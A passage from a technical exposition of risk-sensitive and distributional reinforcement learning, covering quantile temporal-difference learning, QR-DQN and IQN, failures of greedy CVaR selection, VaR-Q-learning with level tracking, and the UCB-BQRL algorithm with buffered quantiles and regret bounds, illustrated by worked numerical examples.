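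The learner applies this quantile projection after every backup. The combined operation is still a contraction in the Wasserstein-infinity distance, W∞, which is the largest gap between two distributions' quantiles at the same level. The distance between two tables is the largest such gap across all states.

Suppose two tables are at most d apart. Discounting reduces the gap to at most γd, and adding the same reward to both sides does not change it. Mixing the return distributions of the next states does not widen it either. A gap of at most γd means that, for every x, the first table's probability of a return up to x lies between the second table's probabilities of a return up to x − γd and up to x + γd. These bounds hold for each next state, so they also hold for the weighted average of the probabilities. The projection then selects some of the quantiles, each of which differs by at most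 γd between the two tables. Repeated backups therefore converge to a single table of m points per state.

Whether the projection increases the distance between two distributions depends on how distance is measured. For example, if one coin pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and another pays 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, the average gap between their quantiles is 0.01. A projection onto one point keeps only the median, which is 0 for the first coin (taking the smallest valid median) and 1 for the second. The projection therefore increases the average gap from 0.01 to 1, but leaves W∞, the largest gap, at 1.

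The limiting table only approximates the true return distribution. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) bounds its W∞ error by 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the true quantile function over a probability interval of length 1/(2m). If the quantile function is continuous, this bound shrinks to zero as m grows. If it jumps, as it does when a disaster is far worse than every other outcome, the bound never falls below the size of the jump.

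Option A, with its one-in-a-thousand loss of 1000, illustrates the problem. With fewer than 500 points, even the lowest quantile level is above 0.001, so all the points lie at 10 and the estimated CVaR is 10 at every risk level. With 600 points, one lies at −1000, but its weight is 1/600, so the estimated 5% CVaR is −23.7 instead of −10.2. With 1,000 points, the estimate is exact.

The projection can cause larger errors over many steps. Suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and each step has a 0.002 chance of a crash that costs 1000 and ends the episode. All other rewards are zero. With 200 points, the lowest quantile level is 0.0025, so at the last step the projection drops the crash and puts every point at 0. At each earlier step, the target again includes only a 0.002 chance of a crash, and the projection drops it again. The table for the start state therefore contains only zeros,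 although about 18% of episodes end in a crash. Nested VaR failed in the same way. Ordinary Q-learning would do better here, because it estimates the true mean of about −181.

### The update from samples

Quantile temporal-difference learning, or QTD, replaces the exact backup with sampled transitions. After observing a reward r and a next state s′, the learner forms m targets r + γθⱼ(s′), one for each point θⱼ(s′) of the next state. It then moves every point of the current state by

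θᵢ(s) ← θᵢ(s) + λ (τᵢ − the share of targets below θᵢ(s)).

This is the gradient step for the quantile loss, averaged over the targets. A point moves down if too many targets lie below it and up if too few do.

Suppose the current state has points 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the next state has points −10, 0, 4 and 10. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the targets are −8, 1, 4.6 and 10. A step size of 0.8 gives these changes:

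| Level τ | Old point | Share of targets below | Change | New point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.375 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.625 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.875 | 5 | 0.75 | +0.1 | 5.1 |

The points spread out because the targets are more dispersed than the points. As with a single quantile, the step size does not depend on the distance to the target, so a learner with small steps needs many updates to move a point to the return of a very bad outcome.

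QTD's convergence was hard to prove because a single update does not behave like a noisy contraction. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) showed that QTD converges with probability one to the fixed points of a family of projected backups. There can be several fixed points when a quantile is not unique, as with the median of a fair coin flip. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) notes that classical temporal-difference learning does not have multiple fixed points.

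### QR-DQN and implicit quantile networks

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues also built a deep version, QR-DQN. It extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from screen images. QR-DQN outputs 200 quantiles of the return for each action, whereas DQN outputs a single value. Its loss is quadratic for small errors and becomes the quantile loss for large ones, so the outputs are only approximately quantiles. On 57 Atari games, QR-DQN's median score was 211% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN and 178% for C51, an earlier algorithm that learns probabilities on a fixed grid of returns. These gains did not come from risk aversion, because QR-DQN chose its actions by the mean of the learned distribution.

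*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) removed the fixed set of quantile levels. Its network, IQN, takes a level τ as an additional input and outputs the return's quantile at that level. Training uses randomly drawn levels, and eight draws for the current state and eight for the next gave most of the long-term benefit. The median score rose to 218%.

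IQN also makes a risk-averse policy easy to build. To estimate the CVaR of an action, the agent draws levels uniformly between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1 and averages the network's outputs. It then takes the action with the highest average, and the backup assumes it will choose by the same rule in the next state. In tests on six games, a policy based on the 10% CVaR scored better than the risk-neutral one on *Asterix* and *Assault* and somewhat worse on *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. These are mean scores, so they do not show whether the lowest-scoring episodes improved. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may help an agent stay alive longer, which in many games brings more points. They left open whether the risk-averse backup converges.

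### Why greedy CVaR selection fails

This method became common, but it was unclear what it optimised. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that it can miss both the nested and the static CVaR optimum. Their proof uses small decision problems with general probabilities, and the numbers below are one instance.

Suppose a gamble consists of two independent draws, each of which fails with probability 0.1, and pays 0 if both fail and 1 otherwise. It pays 0 with probability 0.01, so its 5% CVaR is (0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 0.8. The alternative is a certain payment of 0.01.

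In one problem, the agent chooses between a certain payment and a gamble before the first draw. Under nested CVaR, the gamble is worth 0 because each draw fails more than 5% of the time, so the nested optimum is the certain payment. The greedy agent computes a CVaR of 0.8 from the gamble's whole return distribution. This is more than the certain payment, so it gambles.

In another problem, the agent chooses only if the first draw has failed. The remaining draw has a 5% CVaR of 0, so the greedy agent takes the certain payment of 0.01. Its total return is then 0.01 in a tenth of episodes and 1 in the rest, so its 5% CVaR is 0.01. A policy that always takes the second draw has a 5% CVaR of 0.8 and is the static optimum. This policy is Markov, so the greedy agent's failure is not due to a lack of memory.

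This happens because the greedy agent applies the 5% level afresh in every state, as if the episode began there. After a failed first draw, the episode is already among the worst 10%. The worst 5% of all episodes are the worst half of these, so the relevant level is now 50%, at which the remaining draw has a CVaR of 0.8. For quantiles, Hau and colleagues' VaR-Q-learning corrects greedy selection by carrying the appropriate level from state to state.

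### Tracking a threshold

Lim and Malik instead carry the return threshold η from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and minimise the expected shortfall below it. Their agent proceeds as follows:

1. In the start state, it takes the action with the highest CVaR and sets η to the α-quantile of that action's learned return.
2. After each reward r, it replaces η with (η − r)/γ, the return it still needs to reach the original threshold.
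3. In each later state, it takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall E[(η − Z)₊].

The modified Bellman operator selects the next action in the same way during training.

In the second problem above, the optimal policy has a 5% quantile of 1. After a failed first draw the threshold is still 1, and the expected shortfall is 0.1 for the second draw and 0.99 for the certain payment. The agent therefore correctly takes the draw, which keeps the 5% quantile at 1. But if the learned distribution reflects the greedy policy, its 5% quantile is 0.01. At that threshold the expected shortfall is 0.001 for the draw and 0 for the certain payment, so the agent takes the payment. This keeps the quantile at 0.01, and the agent never discovers that a higher threshold would be better.

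Lim and Malik prove only that, if a unique Markov policy is optimal and some further conditions hold, its return distributions are a fixed point of the operator. They leave open whether the operator converges from other starting points. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) also notes that the operator's behaviour is generally unknown when the current policy is not optimal. The method also stores the same distribution for a state and action at every threshold, although the best future behaviour may depend on the threshold. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that adding the threshold to the state and searching over its starting value can bring the static CVaR as close as desired to the optimum.

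In experiments, Lim and Malik's tracked threshold did better than greedy selection. The simplest test had three decisions in a row, each between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Over the whole episode, the riskier choice is better at CVaR levels above about 0.63, because good and bad luck partly cancel across the independent rewards. For the last decision alone, it is better only above about 0.83. Between these levels, the greedy agent takes the safer reward at the last decision, which is too cautious for the episode as a whole. The tracked threshold achieved a higher CVaR than greedy selection at every level tested.

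They also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using simulated prices fitted to ten large US stocks from 2005 to 2015. The method again performed best, especially at low levels, both in simulation and on real prices from 2016 to 2019. However, the test on real prices was small. Each policy was tested on ten periods of 100 days, so the worst fifth of its results consists of two periods.

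On *Asterix*, with a level of 25% and three training runs, the method gave less variable returns and a better CVaR overall, while greedy selection did worse than a risk-neutral agent on both the mean and the CVaR. None of these tests included the kind of rare catastrophe that motivates low levels.

### How much data a fixed policy needs

Four papers from 2026 examine how accurately a learner can estimate the m quantiles from limited data. All four evaluate a fixed policy, so they give no guarantee for an agent that uses its estimates to choose better actions. They also assume finitely many states and actions, and continuously distributed rewards between 0 and 1.

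Cheng and colleagues draw n transitions for every state–action pair from a simulator, build a model from the observed frequencies, and solve the projected Bellman equation in that model. The W∞ error is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, so an accuracy of ε takes about m/ε² samples per pair. For a fixed m, the errors become normally distributed as n grows, with the smallest variance of any regular estimator. This gives confidence intervals for the average of any smooth function of the return. The guarantee on the normal approximation is weak, though, because its error bound is of order m^(13/4)/n^(1/4). With m = 100 quantiles, the bound becomes informative only beyond roughly 10²⁶ samples per pair, ignoring constants and logarithms.

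Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show that whether finer distributions need more data, as the factor √m suggests, depends on the rewards. If every reward density stays above some positive constant, the W∞ error is of order 1/√n for all m at once. If the densities fall to zero at the ends of the reward range, the same rate holds for W₂, the root-mean-square gap between quantiles, but the bound for W∞ still grows with √m. They also construct a two-state problem in which even the best possible estimator has a W∞ error that grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors, along a sequence of values of m.

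QTD needs no model and can learn as data arrive. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a version that updates every state once per round with a fresh simulated transition. After T rounds, the error is of order √(m/T), again up to logarithmic factors, if the step size shrinks like c/t with a sufficiently large c. The required c grows with m and depends on unknown properties of the problem. Step sizes that shrink like t^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, avoid this tuning but give the slower rate T^(−a/2). With a constant step size λ, the estimates keep fluctuating by an amount of order √λ.

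An evaluator also needs to know how far to trust a single run. In *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) construct confidence intervals from the average of the QTD estimates, including for data from a single continuous trajectory. These intervals have length of order 1/√T, and their coverage is correct in the limit if the evaluator fixes T in advance. An evaluator who stops when the results look good needs intervals that hold at all times simultaneously. Cheng and Zhang construct these too, with length of order √(log log T / T), and prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Both kinds of interval can be built for any weighted sum of the m quantiles, including the CVaR of the projected distribution, which is the average of the lowest αm points when αm is a whole number.

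### What happens at the extreme quantiles

The lowest quantiles are harder to estimate because few outcomes fall near them. An error in the lowest estimate hardly changes the share of targets below it, so QTD corrects the error only weakly. But a share close to zero also varies less from one sample to the next. Cheng, Li and colleagues obtain their rate by tracking the two effects together, whereas a cruder analysis would combine the weakest correction with the largest noise.

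Individual extreme quantiles can still be very inaccurate. In Cheng and Zhang's two-state problem, the variance of the lowest quantile grows almost in proportion to m along their sequence, so using a hundred times as many points makes its typical error about ten times larger. The tail average (CVaR) is more stable because each point contributes little to it. Its error is at most the W₂ error divided by √α, and the W₂ bound does not depend on m. For a given amount of data, the error bound is therefore about seven times higher for the 0.1% CVaR than for the 5% CVaR.

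These rates omit constants that depend on the problem, and rare events make some of them very large. One of the W∞ bounds for densities that vanish at the ends contains the smallest positive transition probability. If that probability is 0.001, the bound is uninformative until each state–action pair has at least 256 million samples times a logarithmic factor. This is an upper bound, so a real learner may need far fewer samples.

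The assumption about rewards is a more basic limitation. All four papers require every reward strictly between 0 and 1 to have positive density in every state and for every action, which rules out a gap between ordinary results and a disaster. Like the continuity condition for Dynamic-QBRM, this excludes option A. The simulations of QTD by Cheng, Li and colleagues do not test the far tail either, since they use a single state with uniformly distributed rewards and seven quantiles, the lowest at the 7% level.

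## The quantile of the total return: VaR-Q-learning

The distributional backup gives the static VaR of a fixed policy, but it does not identify the policy with the highest static VaR. Choosing the action with the best α-quantile in every state fails, as greedy CVaR selection does, because the appropriate level changes during the episode. For VaR, adding the current level to the state gives an exact solution.

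### Why the agent needs a memory

Suppose an agent first loses either 1 or nothing, with equal probability, and reaches the same state in both cases. It can then stop, for a reward of 0, or take a bet that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.92 and −1 otherwise. The agent's objective is to maximize the 5% VaR of the total return.

If the agent always stops, the total is −1 in half of all episodes, so the VaR is −1. If it always bets, it loses the bet and ends with a negative total in 8% of episodes, so the VaR is again −1. Choosing at random between the two does not help, because the chance of a negative total never falls below 8%. The best plan is to bet only after a loss. The total is then negative only if the agent has the early loss and also loses the bet, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, so the VaR is 0.

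No Markov policy can carry out this plan, because the junction is the same state whether or not the agent has lost. The agent could remember the reward so far, but this variable can take a very large number of values. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) shows that the agent only needs to remember the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1. This level is a "summary statistic" of the whole history, and the best action depends only on the level, the state and the time step.

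The level rises after bad luck and falls after good luck. An agent that maximises the median starts at 0.5. If it collects a high reward early, its level drops below 0.5 and it then plays more cautiously. In the junction example, an agent that has lost 1 can accept an 8% chance of losing the bet, although it began with a level of 5%.

### Allocating the level across next states

Let v(s, α) be the highest α-quantile of the remaining return that any policy achieves from state s. Suppose action a leads to the next states s₁, …, sₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and rewards r₁, …, rₙ. Without discounting, the backup of Li and colleagues is

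q(s, α, a) = max over u₁, …, uₙ of the minimum over i of { rᵢ + v(sᵢ, uᵢ) },

subject to p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ ≤ α,

where each uᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the minimum leaves out any next state with uᵢ = 1. The value v(s, α) is then the largest q(s, α, a) over the actions.

The level α is the highest probability with which the agent may miss the target it sets for its total return. The agent divides this allowance among the next states, accepting a probability uᵢ of missing the target after reaching sᵢ. Setting uᵢ = 1 means giving up on the target in that state.

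In the junction example, the two possible first outcomes correspond to the next states. A total of at least 0 requires a level of 0.08 after a loss and 0 otherwise. This uses 0.04, which is within the budget of 0.05. A total of 1 is impossible after a loss, and giving up on that half of the episodes would use 0.5, which exceeds the budget.

Li and colleagues find the best allocation with a greedy procedure. It starts with every uᵢ at 0 and repeatedly raises the level of the next state with the lowest value, since that state sets the minimum, until the budget runs out. One backward pass from the last step gives the best value and action at every level. They suggest comparing these values with the quantiles of the ordinary risk-neutral policy to see whether a risk-sensitive objective is worthwhile, and they apply the method to deciding when to start HIV treatment.

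The computing time stays manageable if rewards are whole numbers. With rewards between −R and R and episodes of length T, the number of different totals and the number of steps in each value function grow only in proportion to RT. With other rewards, the number of steps can grow exponentially. In that case, Li and colleagues recommend rounding the rewards or storing values at a fixed set of levels, for example 10,000.

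The formula also needs a small correction, because Li and colleagues use the smaller of two possible quantiles and the formula gives the larger. Suppose two next states are equally likely and lead with certainty to returns of 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the smaller quantile is 0, but the agent can use its whole budget to disregard the first state, so the formula gives 1. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the formula is correct for VaR, which is the larger quantile. For the smaller quantile, the allocation must use strictly less than α.

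The same paper shows that tracking the level does not work for CVaR when the agent must find the best policy. In the VaR formula, the agent chooses both the actions and the levels to maximise the value, and the order of two maximisations does not matter. In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary chooses the levels to minimise the value. A recursion that picks the best action separately for each level lets the agent respond to the adversary's choice, but a real agent must commit to its policy first. In one small problem, the recursion gives a 50% CVaR of 4, although no policy achieves more than 0. This contradicts an optimality claim in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. The CVaR recursion is correct for evaluating a fixed policy.

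### Drawing the level at random

The allocation requires the transition probabilities and an optimisation at every backup, so it is hard to turn into a learning rule. In their paper on VaR-Q-learning, Hau and colleagues replace it with a single quantile:

q(s, α, a) = VaR_α( r + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′) ),

where s′ is the random next state and u is a random level, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of everything else.

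For a fixed policy, the update with a random level is the distributional backup in another notation. If u is uniform, the u-quantile of a distribution is a random draw from that distribution. A table with the quantile of the return at every level therefore contains the whole return distribution, and looking it up at a random level produces a random return. Adding the reward and letting s′ vary gives a random return from the current state, and the outer VaR_α takes the α-quantile of that return.

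The example with two independent losses shows the difference from nested VaR. An agent loses 1 with probability 0.04 at each of two steps, and α is 0.05. From the second step, the return's u-quantile is −1 for u below 0.04 and 0 for higher u. Nested VaR uses only the quantile at 0.05, which is 0, so it ignores the second loss. If u is instead drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the quantile is −1 in 4% of draws. Adding the first reward gives −2 with probability 0.0016, −1 with probability 0.0768 and 0 otherwise. The 5% VaR of this distribution is −1, the correct static value.

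When the agent also chooses its actions, the maximum inside the backup picks the best action separately for each level u, so the resulting table need not describe the return of any single policy. At the junction, stopping has the higher quantile for u below 0.08, and betting has the higher quantile for u above 0.08. The best values therefore describe a return of 0 with probability 0.08 and 1 with probability 0.92, which is better than the return from either action.

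The backup is still exact. For any target z, the inequality r + γv(s′, u) ≥ z holds exactly when some continuation from s′ misses the target with probability at most u. The share of levels u at which the inequality fails is therefore the smallest achievable probability of missing the target from s′. Averaging this share over the next states gives the smallest probability overall, because the agent can choose the best continuation in each next state separately. The outer VaR_α is then the highest target for which this probability is at most α. Although quantiles are not additive, a recursion works here because the probability of missing a fixed target is an ordinary mean.

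At the start of the junction example, r + v(s′, u) is negative only if the agent loses 1 and u is below 0.08. Both happen with probability 0.04, so the backup gives a 5% VaR of 0, the same value the allocation gave.

### Passing the level on

The agent needs a level for each new state to choose actions from the table. Suppose it is in state s at level α and takes the action a with the highest entry. Its target is then z = q(s, α, a). After receiving r and arriving in s′, it moves to the smallest level u for which r + γv(s′, u) ≥ z. This level is the smallest chance of missing the target that it can achieve from s′.

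In the junction example, the target is 0. After a loss, the agent needs 1 more. The smallest level at which this is possible is 8%, and the best action at that level is to bet. If the agent has lost nothing, a level of 0% is enough and it stops. An agent that applied the original 5% level at the junction would always stop, because the bet's 5% VaR is −1.

VaR-Q-learning stores a value for each level instead of tracking a threshold as Lim and Malik do, so its table can reflect different future behaviour after a good start and after a bad one. The table also covers every level at once, so the agent does not get stuck with a starting target that came from a poor policy.

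An agent that tracks its quantile level also has no reason to abandon its plan, so it avoids the reversals that make static objectives look irrational. Li and colleagues therefore treat the quantile as a family of risk measures that the agent moves between during the episode. They prove a matching form of consistency. If two processes begin with the same distribution and, after every possible first state, one has at least as high a quantile as the other at every level, then it also does at the start.

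### A grid of levels

A computer cannot store a value for every level between 0 and 1, so Hau and colleagues use a grid of J evenly spaced levels. Because values never fall as the level rises, rounding the random level u down to the grid gives a lower bound on the true value, and rounding it up gives an upper bound.

If the agent follows the rule for passing on the level with the lower-bound table, its chance of ending below the table's value is at most α. Rounding shifts the level by at most 1/J at each backup, so an agent with k steps left after the current one does at least as well as the best policy at level α − k/J. In a 100-step episode with 4,096 levels, the agent's 25% quantile is at least as high as the best possible 22.6% quantile. With 256 levels, the total shift could be as large as 99/256, which exceeds 0.25, so this bound on the loss is uninformative, although the actual loss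 may be much smaller.

Rounding down also treats rare disasters differently from the midpoint projection of quantile temporal-difference learning. In the earlier example, each of up to 100 steps has a 0.002 chance of a crash that reduces the return by 1000, and the midpoint projection with 200 points gave the crash no weight. Rounding down with 200 levels instead increases the crash probability at every step, and the table for the start state implies that about 50% of episodes end in a crash, when the true figure is 18%. The lower bound on the 5% VaR is correct at −1000, but the upper bound is 0, and a gap this wide shows that the grid is too coarse. With 4,096 levels, the crash probability in the lower-bound table falls to about 19%, and both bounds on the 5% VaR are −1000.

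### Learning from samples

The backup is a quantile of a random quantity, so a learner can estimate it with the quantile loss. It observes one transition, with reward r and next state s′, and forms the target

y(u) = r + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′).

Because only r and s′ come from the environment and the learner supplies u, a single transition provides a target for every level on the grid. With the plain quantile loss, each entry for the visited state and action moves as in quantile temporal-difference learning. It falls if the share of targets below it exceeds its level α, and rises if the share is smaller.

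For the two independent losses, suppose the second step's values are already correct and the entry for the 5% level is −0.5. On average, 7.84% of the targets lie below it, so the entry falls. At −1.5, only 0.16% lie below it, so the entry rises. It therefore settles at −1. If every target used only the next state's 5% quantile, as under nested VaR, 4% of the targets would lie below −0.5 and the entry would rise to 0.

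Implicit quantile networks also use random levels in their targets. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that VaR-Q-learning differs by selecting the best next action separately for each level, whereas risk-neutral distributional methods choose one action by the mean of the distribution. The paper calls the recursion a "nested VaR Bellman equation", which is confusing because its solution is the static VaR.

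The plain quantile loss complicates the convergence proof because, as with the earlier coin flip, it may not have a unique minimiser. If the targets are −1 and 1 with equal probability and α is 0.5, the learner can settle anywhere between them. The Huber version of the loss, which QR-DQN uses, has the same problem when its quadratic part is narrow, because an estimate near 0 is then on the linear part for both targets and the upward and downward steps cancel.

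Hau and colleagues therefore use a softened loss that is curved everywhere. It bends sharply near zero, as the Huber version does, but further out its slope keeps growing slowly instead of staying constant. A more distant target produces a slightly larger step, so the steps for −1 and 1 balance only at 0 and the minimiser is unique.

The softened loss changes what the learner estimates. In the example with −1 and 1, it gives 0, whereas the VaR at level 0.5 is 1 under Hau and colleagues' definition. Such errors occur when a jump in the distribution falls exactly at the chosen level. A smaller error occurs more generally, because the estimate now depends partly on how far the outcomes are from it. Weakening the extra curvature reduces this dependence but also flattens the loss in the gaps, so the learner moves more slowly there.

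The convergence theorem shows that the table converges with probability one to the fixed point of the softened backup on the grid. It requires the same conditions on visits and step sizes as the theorems for Dynamic-QBRM, but rewards need not have a continuous distribution, because the curvature of the loss makes the minimiser unique. A reward of exactly 10 or −1000 is therefore allowed. However, the limit is the softened value, not the VaR itself, and the theorem does not establish how many samples the learner needs to get close to it.

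### Tests on seven small problems

Hau and colleagues compared policies on seven tabular problems. They ran each policy for 10,000 episodes and reported the 25% quantile of the returns. The alternatives included the risk-neutral policy, nested VaR, and distributional VaR, which applies the same fixed level to the return distribution in every state.

| 25% quantile of the return | Cliff walk | Gambler's ruin |
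|---|---|---|
| Policy that tracks the level | −9.11 | 4.78 |
| Nested VaR | −86.10 | 0.00 |
| Distributional VaR | | 0.00 |
| Risk-neutral | −9.72 | |

In the cliff walk, an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Nested VaR does very poorly here, possibly for the same reason that it fails with the two independent losses. If the chance of a fall at each step is below 25%, the risk of falling doesn't affect the nested value, however many steps the agent spends near the edge. Tracking the level improves on the risk-neutral policy by only 0.61, so most of the benefit in this problem comes from avoiding the wrong risk objective.

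In gambler's ruin, an agent repeatedly decides how much of its money to bet. Nested VaR at the 25% level treats any bet that loses more than a quarter of the time as a certain loss, so the agent has no reason to play, even if the odds are good and a long series of bets would very probably leave it with a profit. This would explain the score of 0.00. The two problems show that nested VaR at the same level can make an agent far too bold or far too timid.

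These results come from solving the recursion with known transition probabilities and 4,096 levels. They test the backup and the rule for passing on the level, but not learning from samples. Hau and colleagues tested the Q-learning version separately with 256 levels and found that its results converged to those of the exact recursion.

A level of 25% is also an easy case. About 2,500 of the 10,000 episodes fall in the lower tail, which provides plenty of bad outcomes for both learning and evaluation. At a level of 0.1%, only about ten episodes would fall there. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform against a rare disaster.

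### What the method leaves out

Hau and colleagues' results cover episodes of fixed length and a table with an entry for each state, level and action. With 256 levels, the table is 256 times as large as in ordinary Q-learning, not counting time steps, which they leave out of the table in practice. Li and colleagues extend their backup to infinite discounted episodes. Their operator is then a contraction with factor γ, so repeated backups starting from a table of zeros converge, but this result assumes known transition probabilities.

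The more serious limitation is that the objective, VaR, ignores how bad the outcomes beyond its quantile are. Betting after an early loss at the junction would remain optimal even if a lost bet reduced the return by 1,000,000. Moving the quantile level makes this worse in one respect, because the agent then takes greater risks after bad luck, when it has the most to recover.

Once the target is out of reach, every remaining action is optimal, since none can change whether the agent meets it. For example, if the target is a total return of 0 and the agent can no longer reach it, the objective treats a final loss of 1 and a final loss of 1000 as equal. If the size of the loss matters, the designer needs a lower quantile level, a separate limit on the worst outcomes, or an objective such as CVaR.

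Quantiles can also be fragile to learn. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026), a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can move outcomes across the chosen level and substantially change a policy's value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (2026) takes up the same objective for deep learning and likewise avoids relying on a single point of the return distribution.

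## Smoothing the quantile when the model must be learned: UCB-BQRL

The convergence theorem for VaR-Q-learning does not bound how much an agent loses while it is still learning. This loss can be large for a quantile objective, because a very small error in a transition probability can change the quantile by a large amount.

Suppose an episode has ten steps. The first action usually leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at each of the remaining nine steps, but sometimes it fails and the agent receives no reward. If the probability of failure is 0.049, the 5% VaR of the return is 9. If it is 0.051, the 5% VaR is 0, although the mean return is only 0.018 lower. An agent that estimates this probability from observed frequencies needs about 47,500 attempts to reduce the standard error to 0.001, and until then it can hardly tell whether the 5% VaR is 9 or 0.

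### Averaging over a band of quantiles

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* deals with this problem by planning with a lower-buffered quantile, which is the average of the quantiles in a band just below the level α:

(1/β) ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from α − β to α.

The width β of the band, called the buffer, lies between 0 and α. When β = α, the band covers the whole tail and the buffered quantile is the CVaR. As β shrinks towards 0, the buffered quantile approaches the VaR from below.

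The table shows the effect on the ten-step example at α = 0.05.

| Probability of failure | VaR | Buffered quantile, β = 0.01 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 9 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 0.045 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.049 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.051 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the failure probability rises from 0.049 to 0.051, the VaR falls by 9 but the buffered quantile falls by only 0.9. In general, the buffered quantiles of two return distributions differ by at most 1/β times the average gap between their quantiles. A wider buffer therefore makes the value less sensitive to estimation errors, but it can also move the value further from the VaR. For example, at a failure probability of 0.049, the VaR is 9 but the buffered quantile is 0.9.

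Buffering makes the agent account for a rare disaster only if the buffer is wide enough. For option A, with its one-in-a-thousand loss, the band at the 5% level includes the loss only if β is greater than 0.049. With any narrower buffer, the agent ignores the loss, just as it would under VaR.

### Planning with an optimistic model

The algorithm is called UCB-BQRL, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Unlike Q-learning, it estimates the transition probabilities themselves. It assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and known rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode goes as follows:

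1. The agent estimates every transition probability by its observed frequency.
2. It forms a confidence set, which contains every model whose probabilities are close enough to these frequencies. The allowed distance shrinks like 1/√n with the number n of visits, and the true model stays in the set throughout with high probability.
3. It searches all models in the set and all deterministic policies, including history-dependent ones, for the pair with the highest buffered quantile.
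4. It runs this policy for one episode, adds the observed transitions to its counts and narrows the buffer.

Choosing the most favourable plausible model encourages exploration. The resulting policy is good if the model is accurate. Otherwise, the agent visits the states where the model was too optimistic and collects data that correct the model.

The recommended buffer in episode t, counting from 0, is β = α/log(e + t). The agent therefore starts by maximising CVaR and moves slowly towards VaR. The buffer is still 13% of α after 2,000 episodes and 7% after a million.

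The planning step also works backwards from the end of the episode, but it stores whole return distributions. At the end, the only distribution is a return of 0 with probability 1. At each earlier step, the planner considers every action with every way of choosing one stored distribution for each possible next state. It uses the distributional backup to combine the chosen distributions and records the choices that produced the result. At the start state, it selects the distribution with the highest buffered quantile and follows the recorded choices.

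The junction example from the previous section shows why the planner has to keep more than one distribution per state. In that example, the agent can stop or bet after either an early loss or no loss. The planner keeps the distributions from both stopping and betting, and can then combine them in four ways because the agent may act differently after a loss than after no loss.

If the agent knows the true probabilities and α is 0.05, always stopping has a buffered quantile of −1 for every β. Betting only after a loss, which is the best plan under VaR, has a buffered quantile of −1.6 at β = 0.05, so the agent at first prefers to stop. It switches to betting after a loss when β falls below 0.02, in the eleventh episode. When β is 0.01 or less, the buffered quantile of betting after a loss is 0, the same as its VaR.

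This planner is mainly a theoretical device. The number of stored distributions can grow exponentially, and the confidence set usually contains infinitely many models. The paper assumes the agent can maximise exactly over these models but does not explain how.

### How much the agent loses while learning

The regret of a quantile learner is the difference between the best achievable VaR and the VaR of the policy it used, summed over all episodes. The bound on this regret depends on the plateau width, written ρ (in earlier sections, ρ stood for a risk measure). For a single policy, the plateau width is α minus the probability that the return is strictly below the policy's VaR. On a graph of the quantiles, it is the length of the flat stretch that ends at level α. The plateau width of the whole problem is the smallest plateau width over all deterministic policies.

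Once β is no larger than ρ, the band lies entirely on the flat stretch for every policy, so the buffered quantile equals the VaR. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is with high probability at most of order

H e^(α/ρ) + (H²/α) √(SAT),

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term covers the episodes in which the buffer is still too wide. The second comes from errors in the estimated model. To bound these errors, the proof runs the same policy in the true and the optimistic model and makes the two runs agree for as long as possible. If they separate at some step, only the later rewards can differ. Adding up the number of later rewards over all H steps gives a factor of about H²/2, and the smoothness of the buffered quantile contributes a factor of 1/β. The second term also contains a constant that grows roughly like √S, so the dependence on the number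 of states is closer to S than to √S.

The first term does not grow with T, but it can be very large. In the junction example, ρ is 0.01 and the buffer is narrow enough after 146 episodes. In the ten-step example with a failure probability of 0.049, ρ is 0.001 and the buffer takes about 5 × 10²¹ episodes to become narrow enough, because the schedule is slow. The theorem also allows faster schedules. If β shrinks like α/(1 + t)^(1/4), about six million episodes are enough, but the second term then grows like T^(3/4) instead of √T. If the designer knew ρ, the agent could use β = ρ from the start, and the bound would be of order (H²/ρ)√(SAT).

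### Earlier bounds

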